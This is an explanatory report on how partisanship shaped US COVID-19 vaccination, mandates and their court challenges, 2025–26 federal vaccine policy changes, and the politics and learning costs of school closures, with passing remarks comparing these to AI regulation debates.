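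Pew still found a 14-point gap that month, although Gallup's had nearly vanished. Pew interviewed people a week or two earlier, so more of Gallup's respondents would have heard the argument over the election date. The two pollsters also asked different questions and classified independents differently.

Democrats changed their minds again after several events in late 2020. In October the FDA told companies to follow trial participants for about two months after their last dose, which in effect ruled out approval before the election. Biden won on 3 November, and six days later Pfizer announced strong results. Pew Research Center's *Intent to Get a COVID-19 Vaccine Rises to 60%* (2020) reported that by late November 60% of the public intended to get a shot and confidence in the development process had risen. Polls cannot separate how much the trial data reassured people from how much Trump's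 defeat did.

A researcher who ran five surveys of about 1,000 people each between April and December 2020 concluded that intentions to get vaccinated were volatile and shifted as the parties' leaders disagreed (Anchorage Daily News' *How political leaders could persuade more Americans to get a COVID-19 vaccination* (2020)). Gallup's polling fits that conclusion better for Democrats than for Republicans, whose willingness to be vaccinated was back near 50% that autumn and stayed there until December. Democratic support for a vaccine that Democrats associated with Trump fell by a third in about two months and recovered in about three.

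### From intentions to vaccinations

At first, the shortage of doses hid the difference between the parties. States gave priority to health workers and older people, and more people wanted appointments than could get them. In April 2021, about 23% of people in counties Biden won were vaccinated, compared with 21% in counties Trump won, according to KERO's *Political gap in vaccine distribution continues to grow, study shows*. By early July, the gap had grown to about 12 points.

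The counties were diverging because the people still unvaccinated were increasingly Republican. KFF (2021), a health-policy research organization, found that 43% of adults were unvaccinated in April, and that 42% of those were Republicans and 36% Democrats. (Like Pew, KFF counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.) By October, 27% of adults were unvaccinated, and 60% of those were Republicans and 17% Democrats. Party predicted vaccination better than age, race, education or health insurance did. Even so, most people in both parties had had at least one dose, including 59% of Republicans.

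### Why credit did not hold Republican support

Many Republicans thought the disease was not dangerous enough to need a vaccine, so they could be proud of Warp Speed and still not want the shot. In KFF's October survey, 88% of unvaccinated Republicans thought the news exaggerated the seriousness of the pandemic, and only 11% worried about getting sick. Vaccinated Republicans were closer to them than to Democrats. Of the vaccinated Republicans, 54% thought the news exaggerated and 25% worried about getting sick, compared with 46% of vaccinated Democrats who worried. Some people who refused the vaccine may have played down the danger afterwards to justify their choice, but Republican doubts about the danger date from February 2020.

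Prior infection gave people another reason to refuse vaccination, since it left them with some immunity. *COVID-19 Vaccination Status, Attitudes, and Values among US Adults in September 2021* found that between December 2020 and September 2021, the share who said they had had COVID-19 rose from 5% to 18%, while the share who thought they were likely to catch it fell from 37% to 20%. These changes went in the same direction among supporters of both parties, so they can't explain much of the widening gap. But the share who thought the vaccines were important for stopping the spread fell from 85% to 74% among Republicans and stayed at 95% among Democrats.

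The change of president probably affected Republican opinion on vaccines, but less than it affects opinion on the economy. Americans often judge conditions by who is in the White House. Gallup reports that Republicans' confidence in the economy rose by 73 points between October 2016 and February 2017, as Trump replaced Barack Obama. By contrast, Republican willingness to get vaccinated was never high, even in 2020, and it fell by only 5 points between late November and the end of that year. But most adults did not have to decide until the spring of 2021, when Biden was the president urging them to get vaccinated. When he proposed in July to send people door to door to offer the vaccine, some Republicans in Congress treated it as a threat to liberty. Vaccine mandates that summer and autumn made the dispute worse.

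The media's contribution is harder to determine. Tucker Carlson, who had warned about the virus early on Fox News, spent many broadcasts in 2021 questioning the vaccines. Fridman and colleagues suggest that differences in media exposure drove the parties apart, partly because trust in the media diverged as vaccine attitudes did, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish causation.

Trump wanted credit for the vaccines, but he also gave supporters reasons for suspicion, accusing the FDA and the Democrats of delaying Pfizer's results to deny him a victory before the election. Vice President Mike Pence got his shot on live television in December 2020. Trump got his privately at the White House the next month, and the public learned of it only in March, when he also recommended the vaccine in a Fox interview.

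On 21 August 2021 Trump told a rally in Cullman, Alabama, "I recommend take the vaccines." Some of the crowd booed, and he answered, "No, that's OK. That's all right. You got your freedoms," according to NBC News' *Trump booed at Alabama rally after telling supporters to get vaccinated*. Only 28% of people in Cullman County were vaccinated, according to The Cullman Times' *Trump encourages vaccinations, denounces Afghanistan exit* (2021). Rallygoers are hardly typical Republicans, and most of this crowd may have had no objection. Still, boos from some of his keenest supporters pushed him into presenting the shot as a matter of personal freedom. A leader may be able to set his supporters' opinion early in a crisis and find it hard to change later.

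### Endorsement experiments

*Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink, Chu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a clearer signal from Republican leaders would have helped, using a survey experiment with 1,480 Republicans. Some saw prominent Republicans endorse the vaccine, including a video of Trump. Others saw Democrats endorse it, including a video of Biden, and a control group saw neither. Among the unvaccinated, the Republican endorsement raised stated intention to get vaccinated by 5.7% relative to the control group and by 7.0% relative to the Democratic endorsement. The Republican endorsement seems to have worked by changing people's idea of what Republican politicians would want them to do. Republicans who saw the Democratic endorsement were less willing than the control group to encourage others to get vaccinated.

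*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) describes a smaller trial of 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who watched Trump endorse the vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether they intended to get it. The trial had so few people that the true effect could be much smaller.

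*Endorsements vs. information* describes an October 2020 experiment in which people considered a hypothetical vaccine with a named endorser. Trump's endorsement raised interest among Republicans but lowered it among Democrats, consistent with the previous month's polls. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* found only mixed evidence for a Trump effect in April 2021. By then half of adults had had a shot, so the study's unvaccinated participants were more resistant than people in earlier experiments, and political argument had hardened many opinions.

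All these studies measured what people said they would do, but Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, measured vaccinations. They made a 27-second advertisement from news clips of Trump recommending the vaccine, and in October 2021 they spent just under $100,000 showing it on YouTube. They showed it in 1,014 counties, chosen at random from those where fewer than half of residents were vaccinated. It ran 11.6 million times, most often before videos from the Fox News channel.

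The campaign added an average of 103 first doses per county, or about 104,000 across all 1,014 counties. That would be roughly $1 per dose, while other programs that worked cost $24 or more per vaccination.

The estimate is weak, however. Its standard error was 79 doses, so the effect could plausibly have been zero. Larsen and colleagues report a P value of 0.097, meaning that chance alone would produce a gain this large about one time in ten. But their test was one-tailed, which ignores the possibility that the advertisement discouraged vaccination, and a two-tailed test would roughly double the P value. When they weighted counties by population, the effect was smaller and no longer significant even by their own standard.

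The advertisement worked better in counties where Trump had won less than about 69% of the 2016 vote than in his strongest counties. This resembles the earlier finding that the most conservative counties barely responded when Republican governors urged people to stay home. Yet unvaccinated Republicans trusted Trump most on the vaccine. In a survey by Larsen and colleagues, 40% had a great deal of confidence in his vaccine advice in August and September 2021, compared with 23% for their own doctor's and 11% for scientists'. The share for doctors had been 35% in the spring.

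### Deaths by party

Did the gap in vaccination cost lives? Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, matched 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio from 2018 to 2021 with voter records from 2017. From the deaths in 2018 and 2019 they estimated how many people in each party, county and age group would have died without a pandemic. The excess death rate is the percentage by which actual deaths exceeded that number:

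excess death rate = (actual deaths − expected deaths) ÷ expected deaths

| Period | Republicans | Democrats | Difference after adjusting for age and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020–March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points |
| April–December 2021 | 25.8% | 18.1% | +7.7 points |

In the first year of the pandemic, Republican and Democratic voters had about the same excess death rate. After every adult could get a vaccine, the rate was 43% higher among Republicans than Democrats. The difference was largest in counties with low vaccination rates and close to zero in those with the highest.

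This timing is the best evidence that vaccines were responsible, but the study can't prove it. Wallace and colleagues did not know who was vaccinated or what anyone died of, and their records covered about 83.5% of American deaths. They adjusted for age and state but had no data on individuals' health, income or insurance, which may have mattered more once the Delta variant arrived in the summer of 2021. Nearly all of the gap came from Ohio, and the gap in Florida was not significant over the whole period. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. An earlier version of the paper, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, put the gap after vaccines became available at 10.4 points, so its size depends a good deal on the data and adjustments.

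Another study, *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability*, found a partisan difference before most people could get vaccinated. Between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties. But this study compared whole counties, whereas Wallace and colleagues could compare individual voters. The Wallace finding also fits the 2020 phone data, in which the parties' behavior differed by only a few points. If politics caused many deaths, most of them probably came after the spring of 2021.

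### Childhood vaccines and federal policy to 2026

Republican doubts about the COVID-19 vaccine extended to other vaccines. In the 2020 panel, Republicans' intention to get a flu shot fell while Democrats' did not, and their opinion of vaccines in general fell faster than Democrats' did. *Spillover of Vaccine Hesitancy into Adult COVID-19 and Influenza* found in August 2022 that general hesitancy was higher among Republicans, Black participants and people with no religion, and that it overlapped heavily with refusal of the COVID-19 vaccine. A single survey can't show which doubt came first. In Gallup's polls, the share of Republicans who called it extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children fell from 52% in 2019 to 26% in 2024, while the share of Democrats fell only from 67% to 63%, so the party gap grew from 15 points to 37.

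Behavior changed less. The share of kindergartners vaccinated against measles fell from about 95% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25. These figures do not record parents' politics, and most parents in both parties still vaccinate their children. But measles spreads so easily that small declines matter, and the United States had more than 2,000 cases in 2025, the most in over 30 years.

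Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had led a group that campaigned against vaccines, and he ran for president as a Democrat and then as an independent before endorsing Trump in 2024. Trump chose him as health secretary, and the Senate confirmed him in February 2025 by 52 votes to 48, with Mitch McConnell the only Republican voting against. In May Kennedy ended the federal recommendation that healthy children and pregnant women get the COVID-19 vaccine. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and appointed new ones. In August his department canceled almost $500 million worth of projects, 22 in all, to develop vaccines using mRNA, the technology behind Warp Speed's two quickest successes.

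By that September, a Republican official could praise Operation Warp Speed and oppose the vaccines it had produced. At a Senate hearing that month, Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and doctor, asked Kennedy whether Trump deserved a Nobel Prize for the program. Kennedy said yes. Cassidy then asked how that was consistent with canceling the mRNA contracts.

The changes then reached long-established childhood vaccines. In December 2025 Kennedy's committee voted to stop recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B shot at birth, and in January 2026 the CDC cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases it advised vaccinating all children against. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and in March a federal judge put the new schedule on hold. Several states with Democratic governors, including California, Oregon and Washington, had already formed alliances to issue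 their own vaccine advice, while Florida's Republican administration had announced plans to end school vaccine requirements.

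## Did vaccine mandates raise uptake or provoke a backlash?

COVID-19 vaccine mandates both raised uptake and provoked a backlash. Most countries that required proof of vaccination for restaurants, events or work probably vaccinated more people as a result. The rules also angered many people who still refused the vaccine, but the evidence that this anger lowered vaccination later is much weaker. In the United States, mandates can't have started the vaccination gap between Democrats and Republicans, because it was already wide when the first mandates took effect in the summer of 2021.

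### The rules and the state bans

In February 2021 Israel began to require its Green Pass, a certificate of vaccination or recovery, at gyms, theaters and hotels. Denmark, Germany, Italy, France and the Canadian provinces introduced similar certificates later that year. In August New York City became the first American city to require proof of vaccination for indoor dining and gyms. Some certificates also accepted a recent negative test, which let unvaccinated people in. But *More Convergence on Coercion* (2026) points out that governments in Australia, Europe and Asia often omitted or later dropped the test option, so people who refused the vaccine had to give up the activity.

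By May 2022 about four in ten American employers had some form of vaccine mandate, according to *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?* (Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung, 2023). The meat company Tyson Foods reported that the vaccinated share of its workforce rose from less than half in August 2021 to more than 96% by late October, though that figure leaves out anyone who quit.

Nineteen states required vaccination for groups such as state employees, and 22 banned such requirements, according to CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say*. Most of the bans applied to government bodies, and some also covered private businesses.

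On 9 September 2021 President Biden announced a set of federal rules.

| Rule | Who had to be vaccinated | Test option | What courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Workers at firms with 100 or more employees, about 84 million people | Weekly test and a mask | Supreme Court blocked it, January 2022 |
| Medicare and Medicaid | About 10 million workers at health facilities that take federal money | None | Supreme Court allowed it, January 2022 |
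| Federal contractors | Employees of companies with federal contracts | None | A federal judge blocked it, December 2021 |
| Federal employees | Civilian staff of the executive branch | None | A federal judge blocked it, January 2022 |

The OSHA rule placed the legal duty on firms, but workers had to get the shot or take the tests. By contrast, most proposed AI safety rules would affect only developers. Republicans fought the OSHA rule in court and in Congress. In December the Senate voted 52 to 48 to overturn it, with two Democrats joining every Republican, but the House never took up the measure.

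### The two Supreme Court decisions

The Supreme Court ruled on the OSHA and Medicare rules on 13 January 2022. Both decisions concerned what Congress had authorized a federal agency to do, and neither changed the Court's 1905 ruling upholding a state's power to require vaccination.

Six justices blocked the OSHA rule. OSHA may regulate dangers at work, but the majority reasoned that COVID-19 is mostly a general risk of daily life because people also catch it at home, at school and at sports events. They also noted that a worker can't undo a vaccination after work. In their view, a rule for 84 million people needed clear permission from Congress, which OSHA lacked. The three liberal justices dissented, arguing that the law tells OSHA to protect workers from grave dangers, including new ones, and that the virus spreads easily in shared indoor workplaces.

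Five justices let the Medicare rule stand. Congress had told the health secretary to set conditions that protect patients in facilities that take federal money, and hospitals already had to meet infection-control rules. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had voted against the OSHA rule, joined the three liberals.

The decisions left states free to require vaccination or ban such requirements, so Americans' obligations still depended largely on which party ran their state.

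### Evidence that mandates raised uptake

*COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Vaccine Uptake* (Karaivanov, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared the change in vaccinations in Canadian provinces that had announced vaccination certificates with the change in provinces that had not yet done so. After an announcement, weekly first doses rose by more than 60%.

The researchers simulated each province without a certificate to estimate how many of these people would have been vaccinated anyway, and they made similar estimates for three European countries. *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake*, by another team, also gives estimates for those three countries, up to the end of the year. The table shows the estimated gain in the share of people with at least one dose.

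| Country | Karaivanov and colleagues, to 31 October 2021, people aged 12 and over | *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake*, to the end of 2021, whole population |
|---|---|---|
| France | 8 points | 13.0 points |
| Italy | 12 points | 9.7 points |
| Germany | 4.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Canada | Up to 5 points, depending on the province | No estimate |

These effects are large, but so are the margins of error. The effect for Italy in the first column could be anywhere from 5 to 15 points.

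Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer compared each of six countries that introduced COVID certificates with a weighted mix of countries that had none, chosen to match its earlier vaccination trend. Vaccinations rose from about 20 days before a certificate took effect until about 40 days after. According to the University of Oxford, where both worked, the gains came in France, Israel, Italy and Switzerland, which had all started with below-average coverage. There was no significant effect in Germany, where coverage was already high, or in Denmark, which was short of vaccine. People under 30 responded most.

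The second team in the table found that the German effect became significant only in late November, when certificates were extended to workplaces. Mills and Rüttenauer studied the earlier period, which would explain why their result for Germany seems to conflict with the table.

American mandates were narrower and usually produced smaller gains. State rules for health workers raised vaccination by 2.9 to 6.0 percentage points, according to *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers*. About 84% to 88% of these workers were already vaccinated, and the whole gain came in the first four weeks. Letting workers test instead of getting vaccinated weakened the effect. Mandates raised vaccination among nursing-home staff by 5.4 points without a test option and by 2.2 points with one, according to *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*.

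City vaccine mandates for restaurants and gyms may have had no effect. Pharmacy Times' *US vaccine mandates during COVID-19 did not raise vaccination rates* reports on a study of nine cities that found no consistent rise in first doses and no consistent fall in cases or deaths. Elijah Neilson, the study's corresponding author, explained that most willing people had already been vaccinated when the mandates began. Mercatus Center's *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes* notes that people could also easily avoid the mandates by eating in a nearby town.

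The evidence on deaths also mostly favors mandates. Christopher Ruhm of the University of Virginia found that states with vaccine mandates had fewer excess deaths and states that banned mandates had more (HealthDay's *State-Level COVID-19 Restrictions Helped Save Lives*). These policies may not have caused the difference, because the states also differed in many other ways, including how willing their residents were to be vaccinated without a mandate.

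### The case that mandates did harm

Bardosh, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2022) make the fullest case against mandates in *The unintended consequences of COVID-19 vaccine policy*. They accept that the vaccines reduced severe illness and that mandates probably raised vaccination rates somewhat, but argue that mandates damaged the trust governments would need for later vaccines and emergencies.

They also argue that officials gave inconsistent reasons for vaccination. Governments first presented it as a way to protect vulnerable people, then to stop the spread, and by late summer 2021 to keep hospitals from filling up. Meanwhile, studies showed that protection against infection faded considerably within 12 to 16 weeks, which undermined the argument that a vaccinated waiter made customers safe. Many American employers and universities also ignored immunity from a previous infection, although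 it protected well against severe disease. Conservative media reported these inconsistencies widely, and Bardosh and colleagues believe the coverage increased distrust of the CDC.

Bardosh and colleagues also object to the way leaders talked, which they say made vaccination a test of who was a good citizen and did little to persuade people with specific worries about safety. Biden, for example, called the outbreak a pandemic of the unvaccinated and warned them of "a winter of severe illness and death".

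The paper presents its claims as hypotheses, yet its summary states that the evidence "strongly suggests" damage to trust and vaccine confidence. Much of that evidence comes from surveys of what people said they would do. In an October 2021 survey, 70% of unvaccinated Americans said they would leave their job if their employer required vaccination with no test option. In practice, far fewer did. New York City fired 1,430 municipal workers for refusing vaccination, according to the Mercatus Center, which was less than 1% of the workforce.

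### Reactance experiments

Reactance, or resistance to a perceived loss of freedom, is the usual psychological explanation for a backlash. Sprengholz, Betsch and Böhm (2021), in *Reactance revisited*, tested this explanation in Germany and the United States just as vaccinations were beginning. They asked people to imagine that vaccination was voluntary, mandatory or unavailable because of a shortage. In the German experiment, with 973 participants, the imagined mandate carried a €2,000 fine for refusing.

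The mandate mainly angered people who had not wanted the vaccine. Among the 1,394 Americans, those who felt more reactance (anger at a threat to their freedom) were more inclined to protest and look for ways to avoid the shot. They were also less inclined to be vaccinated against chickenpox, which the mandate did not cover. But the researchers call the chickenpox effect rather small, and all the choices were hypothetical.

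Related surveys had similar findings. In *Vaccination policy reactance*, people who felt more reactance to a mandate were less likely to intend to get a flu shot. In a British survey, *The potential impact of vaccine passports on inclination to accept COVID-19 vaccinations*, the prospect of vaccine passports made undecided people less inclined on balance to get the vaccine. The researchers say they can't tell whether this would lead anyone to refuse it.

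Other experiments found no backlash. *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* (Albarracin, Jung and colleagues, 2021) reports four American studies. In the last, 606 adults imagined that their employer either required vaccination against a new disease or left the choice to them. On a scale from 1 to 5, intention to get vaccinated averaged 3.59 with the requirement and 3.36 without it. People prone to reactance, the urge to resist limits on one's freedom, responded to the requirement about as favorably as others did.

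Sprengholz and colleagues asked who became angry and what those people intended to do, while Albarracin and colleagues measured the average effect on everyone. A mandate can raise vaccination on average and still make a minority more stubborn. An employer's requirement may also provoke less anger than a government fine.

### Boosters and flu shots

Stephen Rains and Adam Richards studied actual vaccinations rather than intentions. They found no significant change in COVID-19 vaccination in the 19 states that had introduced mandates, though CIDRAP notes that small effects would not show up in their data. They also found that fewer people got boosters in the following months, and fewer adults and children got flu shots in 2021–22, in those states than in the 22 that had banned mandates. They interpreted this as a harmful effect of the mandates.

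Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, reran the analysis and disputed the result. Rains and Richards had compared states as if they all had the same COVID-19 vaccination rate, which can mislead. If a mandate state and a ban state both reached 70%, for example, the mandate state's residents were probably less willing to get vaccinated, because they needed a mandate to reach the rate that the ban state reached without pressure. They would then get fewer flu shots even if the mandate had no effect on flu vaccination.

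Fitzgerald removed the adjustment for the COVID-19 vaccination rate and changed nothing else. In the table, a negative number means lower uptake in mandate states than in ban states.

| Vaccine | With the adjustment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 booster | −0.072 | +0.045 |
| Flu, adults | −0.119 | +0.058 |
| Flu, children | −0.179 | +0.079 |

Rains and Richards replied with new estimates that also adjusted for people's attitudes and flu vaccination before the mandates. Their original result held, but they had kept the disputed adjustment. In *Response to “Reply to Fitzgerald”* (2024), Fitzgerald reports that all the estimates became positive when he removed it again. He doesn't claim that mandates raised flu vaccination, because states that chose mandates may have had residents who were keener to get vaccinated. The comparison between states therefore offers little support for a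 backlash, but it can't rule one out.

### How the two sets of results fit together

A vaccine mandate can raise uptake and provoke a backlash at the same time, because people respond to it differently. Suppose that, of 100 people, 70 are vaccinated, 20 are unsure or haven't got around to it, and 10 are firmly opposed. If a mandate persuades 8 of the 20 and infuriates the 10, uptake rises by 8 points, but a survey of the unvaccinated would find more anger and more distrust of other vaccines. Actual studies fit this example. *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake* reviewed 16 studies and found higher uptake in 12, but certificates did not persuade people who didn't want one. Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung likewise found little sign of backfire in whole populations, and little success with the strongly hesitant.

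Most uptake studies cover only a few months. *Association Between State-Issued COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Vaccine Administration Rates*, which covers 12 states and Washington, D.C., stops eight weeks after each announcement. Such studies could miss a loss of trust that appears years later, when a parent decides about a child's vaccine. Researchers are still measuring what happened after governments removed mandates, in a project on Australia, France, Italy and California (*Impact of vaccine mandates and removals on COVID-19 vaccine uptake in Australia*).

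The effect also varied by place. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, which Mills directs, advises governments to consider existing coverage, hesitancy and trust in the authorities before adopting certificates. Austria shows the risk of not doing so. In February 2022 it became the first country in Europe to require vaccination of nearly all adults, with fines of up to €3,600. About a fifth of adults were still unvaccinated, and the law barely changed that. According to *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe*, daily doses fell after the mandate, though demand was probably already falling. The government suspended the law six days before police were due to start issuing fines, and later withdrew it amid growing polarization (*Determinants of COVID-19 vaccine fatigue*).

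### Whether mandates caused the party gap

Mandates did not create the party gap in willingness to be vaccinated, which was already 38 points in Gallup's polls at the end of 2020. Republican-led states began banning mandates in March 2021, and the first large state and city mandates came in late July. By then, the vaccination gap between Biden and Trump counties was about 12 points.

The vaccination gap between Democratic and Republican counties barely changed after Biden announced the federal rules. KFF put it at about 13 points both in mid-September 2021, just after the announcement, and in January 2022. If the rules had mainly driven Republicans away from the vaccine, the gap should have grown. However, some rules applied in both kinds of county and may have raised vaccination in Republican ones, which could have hidden a backlash among other residents.

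The prospect of a mandate may have deterred some people from getting vaccinated before any mandate existed. *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* (Brosi, Tung and colleagues, 2026) compared counties on either side of state borders before and after one of the states banned mandates. Where governors banned them by executive order, weekly first doses rose by about 40% more than in the neighboring counties for the next eight weeks. The rise was concentrated in counties with more Trump voters. The researchers suggest that people who had feared compulsion felt free to choose the vaccine once their governor had ruled out a mandate.

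This is the opposite of what many public health officials predicted, and it may not hold up. The researchers found no effect in states whose legislatures passed the bans, or in all 21 states combined. Also, many of the executive orders came in April and May 2021, when states were opening vaccination to all adults on different dates, which could explain part of the rise.

Mandates more plausibly widened the partisan gap over government authority. Opposing them let Republican politicians defend personal freedom without criticizing a vaccine that Trump wanted credit for. The freedom argument also gave vaccinated people a reason to side with the unvaccinated.

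### School vaccine rules in 2025 and 2026

States have long required children to have certain vaccines before they start school. Mello (2022) summarizes evidence from before the pandemic that these rules raise vaccination and reduce outbreaks, and that states allowing only medical exemptions have higher vaccination rates. California, Louisiana and Washington, D.C., planned to add the COVID-19 vaccine to their school requirements, but California and Louisiana later dropped their plans.

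Instead, many legislators tried to loosen the existing rules. Boston University researchers found that state bills to weaken vaccine requirements or widen exemptions rose sharply from 2021 to 2023, and at times outnumbered bills to strengthen them. Many of these bills never pass, so they are better evidence of what politicians thought voters wanted than of changes in the law.

The share of kindergartners exempt from at least one vaccine has risen too, from 2.5% in the 2019–20 school year to 3.6% in 2024–25, the highest the CDC had recorded. Nearly all the exemptions were for religious or personal reasons rather than medical ones. The share was above 5% in 17 states and about 15% in Idaho. Exemption counts don't show whether parents are reacting to COVID-19 mandates, have other doubts about vaccines or find the paperwork easier. In September 2025, for example, Texas began letting parents download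 the exemption form instead of requesting it by mail.

At the start of 2026 every state still required some vaccines for school, but several Republican officials were trying to change that. Idaho passed a law in 2025 that bars most businesses and government bodies from requiring medical treatment, including vaccines. Florida's health department can remove four vaccines, including those for hepatitis B and chickenpox, from the school list by itself, but only the legislature can remove others, such as those for measles and polio.

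Republicans did not all agree on religious exemptions from school vaccine requirements. In January 2025 West Virginia's new Republican governor, Patrick Morrisey, ordered schools to accept them. That March the state's Republican-controlled House of Delegates voted down a bill to write them into law, and the state school board told schools to keep enforcing the old rule. In December the state's highest court paused a ruling in favor of parents who wanted exemptions. The same month the US Supreme Court told a lower court to reconsider a challenge by Amish families to New York's refusal of religious exemptions.

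## What did long school closures cost, and did the left pay for them?

Long school closures set American children's learning back considerably, especially in math, and schools have made up only part of the loss. Democrats probably lost some votes over closures in 2021, but the measured effect is small, and the evidence for 2022 and 2024 is only suggestive. Republicans were usually the ones rejecting precautions over masks and vaccines, but Democratic areas kept schools closed for longer than much of Europe did, which did a lot of harm to children who were at little risk themselves. Closures are therefore an awkward precedent for people who want strict AI rules.

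### Who decided when schools reopened

Governors of both parties closed schools in the spring of 2020, and in the fall most governors, regardless of party, left the choice to school districts, according to Michigan State University (2021). The country has about 13,000 districts. Districts had little formal federal advice on reopening until the CDC issued guidance in February 2021, according to *Consistency between household and county measures of K-12 onsite schooling* (2021).

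California let schools reopen once their county's infection figures were low enough, but it left the decision to each district, which could prolong closures. Berkeley's district could have opened its elementary schools on 13 October 2020 but waited until the following spring. *School in the time of Covid* argues that this system separated reopening from public health. The health department's role ended when it gave permission, and the average district had no epidemiologists of its own.

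In much of Europe, national or regional governments decided when schools reopened. Dutch schools reopened in May 2020 and Spanish schools after the summer, according to *The role of scientific output in public debates in times of crisis* (2021). Several countries, including the Netherlands, Germany and England, closed schools again that winter, but many large American districts did not open at all in the fall. Spacing advice also made reopening harder. Until March 2021 the CDC advised six feet between students, which left room for roughly half a class in a normal classroom, while many European schools used about one meter.

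### Party, unions and case rates

The best-known study of the fall 2020 decisions is by the political scientists Michael Hartney and Leslie Finger, who compared the plans of about 10,000 districts with local politics and infection rates. Ujifusa (2020), in *Untangling the Role of Trump, Unions, and Politics in School Reopening Decisions*, gives the main results of their working paper:

| Districts compared | Chance of opening fully remote |
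|---|---|
| County gave Trump 40% of its 2016 vote, or 60% | 27%, or 10% |
| No collective bargaining with a union, or bargaining (about 1,500 districts) | 15%, or 40% |
| No cases per 10,000 residents, or 20 | 1 point higher with 20 |

*Politics, Markets, and Pandemics* (Hartney and Finger, 2021), the published version, again found little connection between the severity of the virus and whether districts opened in person. Districts in counties with more Catholic schools were somewhat more likely to open in person, perhaps because parents there could more easily leave the public schools.

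The study covers only the start of the school year. It uses county-level votes and cases, although district borders often don't match county borders. For most districts it had no data on bargaining and used district size as a proxy for union strength. Hartney and Finger themselves call this a "noisy measure" in Education Next's *Remote or In-Person Reopening Decisions Are Linked to Trump 2016 Vote Share*.

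*Assessing School District Decision Making* (Christian, Jacob and Singleton, 2025) tracked Ohio's districts week by week. When new cases rose, a district became less likely to teach in person the next week, though this response weakened as the year went on. About two-thirds of the districts switched between remote and in-person teaching at least once, and among those, local cases predicted the choice better than politics did (Chalkbeat, *More than politics*, 2022). The districts that never switched fit the partisan account, since those in person all year were mostly rural and Republican and those remote all year were mostly urban and Democratic.

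The two studies can both be right. Party and place largely determined how cautious a district was initially, and the districts that were willing to change responded to case numbers. Politics mattered most in the districts that stayed remote all year, which had the longest and most damaging closures.

Partisanship is also hard to separate from COVID-19 risk. Harris and Strunk (2021), in *How Did Ed. Leaders Decide Whether to Reopen Schools In Person*, point out that Black and Hispanic Americans died of COVID-19 at higher rates and are more likely to live in dense cities and to vote for Democrats. When they adjusted for all these factors, districts with more cases were less likely to open in person, but politics and demographics still mattered more.

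*The Politics of School Reopening during COVID-19* (Singer, Marsh and colleagues, 2023) draws on 56 interviews with school leaders in Denver, Detroit, New Orleans, Portland and Washington, D.C., all heavily Democratic cities. Officials followed public health guidance closely and also used it as political cover. They planned a delayed reopening and mostly kept to the plan, even where cases later reached new highs. Unions pressed for safety measures, but charter schools, which are publicly funded, separately run and mostly not unionized, reopened on similar timelines. Leaders of both kinds of school feared that teachers would quit. Union power was therefore only part of the reason for the delay.

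### Trump's demand in July 2020

On 6 July 2020 Trump posted that schools must open in the fall, and two days later he threatened to cut the funding of those that didn't. The American Academy of Pediatrics had urged in June that students be physically present in school. On 10 July it joined the two national teachers' unions and the superintendents' association in a statement that opposed withholding money and asked politicians to leave the decision to health experts.

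In a Pew survey taken the week after Trump's threat, 36% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats wanted schools to teach in person five days a week. No matching survey was taken before the threat, so the 30-point gap may already have existed. Ujifusa reports that many Democrats came to dislike reopening after Trump's remarks, but Hartney told him that because the president had made it a national issue, there was no way to study what would have happened otherwise.

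The timing suggests that Trump's comments on schools had some effect. Governors of both parties acted alike in the spring, but in the fall, districts in heavily Democratic counties were almost three times as likely to open fully remote, and those in heavily Republican counties nearly 1.8 times as likely to open in person, according to Michigan State University. The virus alone is unlikely to explain that split, since the heaviest outbreaks had moved to Trump-voting counties over the summer. But many Republicans had wanted restrictions lifted since April, before Trump said much about schools.

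### What students lost

Between 2019 and 2022, math scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of a national sample of students, fell by 8 points in eighth grade and 5 in fourth, the largest falls since the math test began in 1990. Reading scores fell by 3 points in both grades. By 2024, fourth-grade math had recovered 2 points, eighth-grade math had not changed, and reading had fallen by another 2 points in both grades.

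To separate the effect of remote teaching from everything else that happened to children during the pandemic, a team including the economists Dan Goldhaber and Thomas Kane compared students by how long they had learned at home, using the test scores of 2.1 million students from before and during the pandemic. Students who attended in person for nearly all of 2020–21 lost about 20% of a normal year's math learning, while those at home for most of that year lost about 50%, according to a New York Times article that the conservative blog Hot Air (2022) excerpted. The difference, about 30% of a school year, is a rough estimate of the math learning lost to the extra remote teaching. The losses were greatest in poor schools that stayed remote, so closures widened the gap between poor and better-off students.

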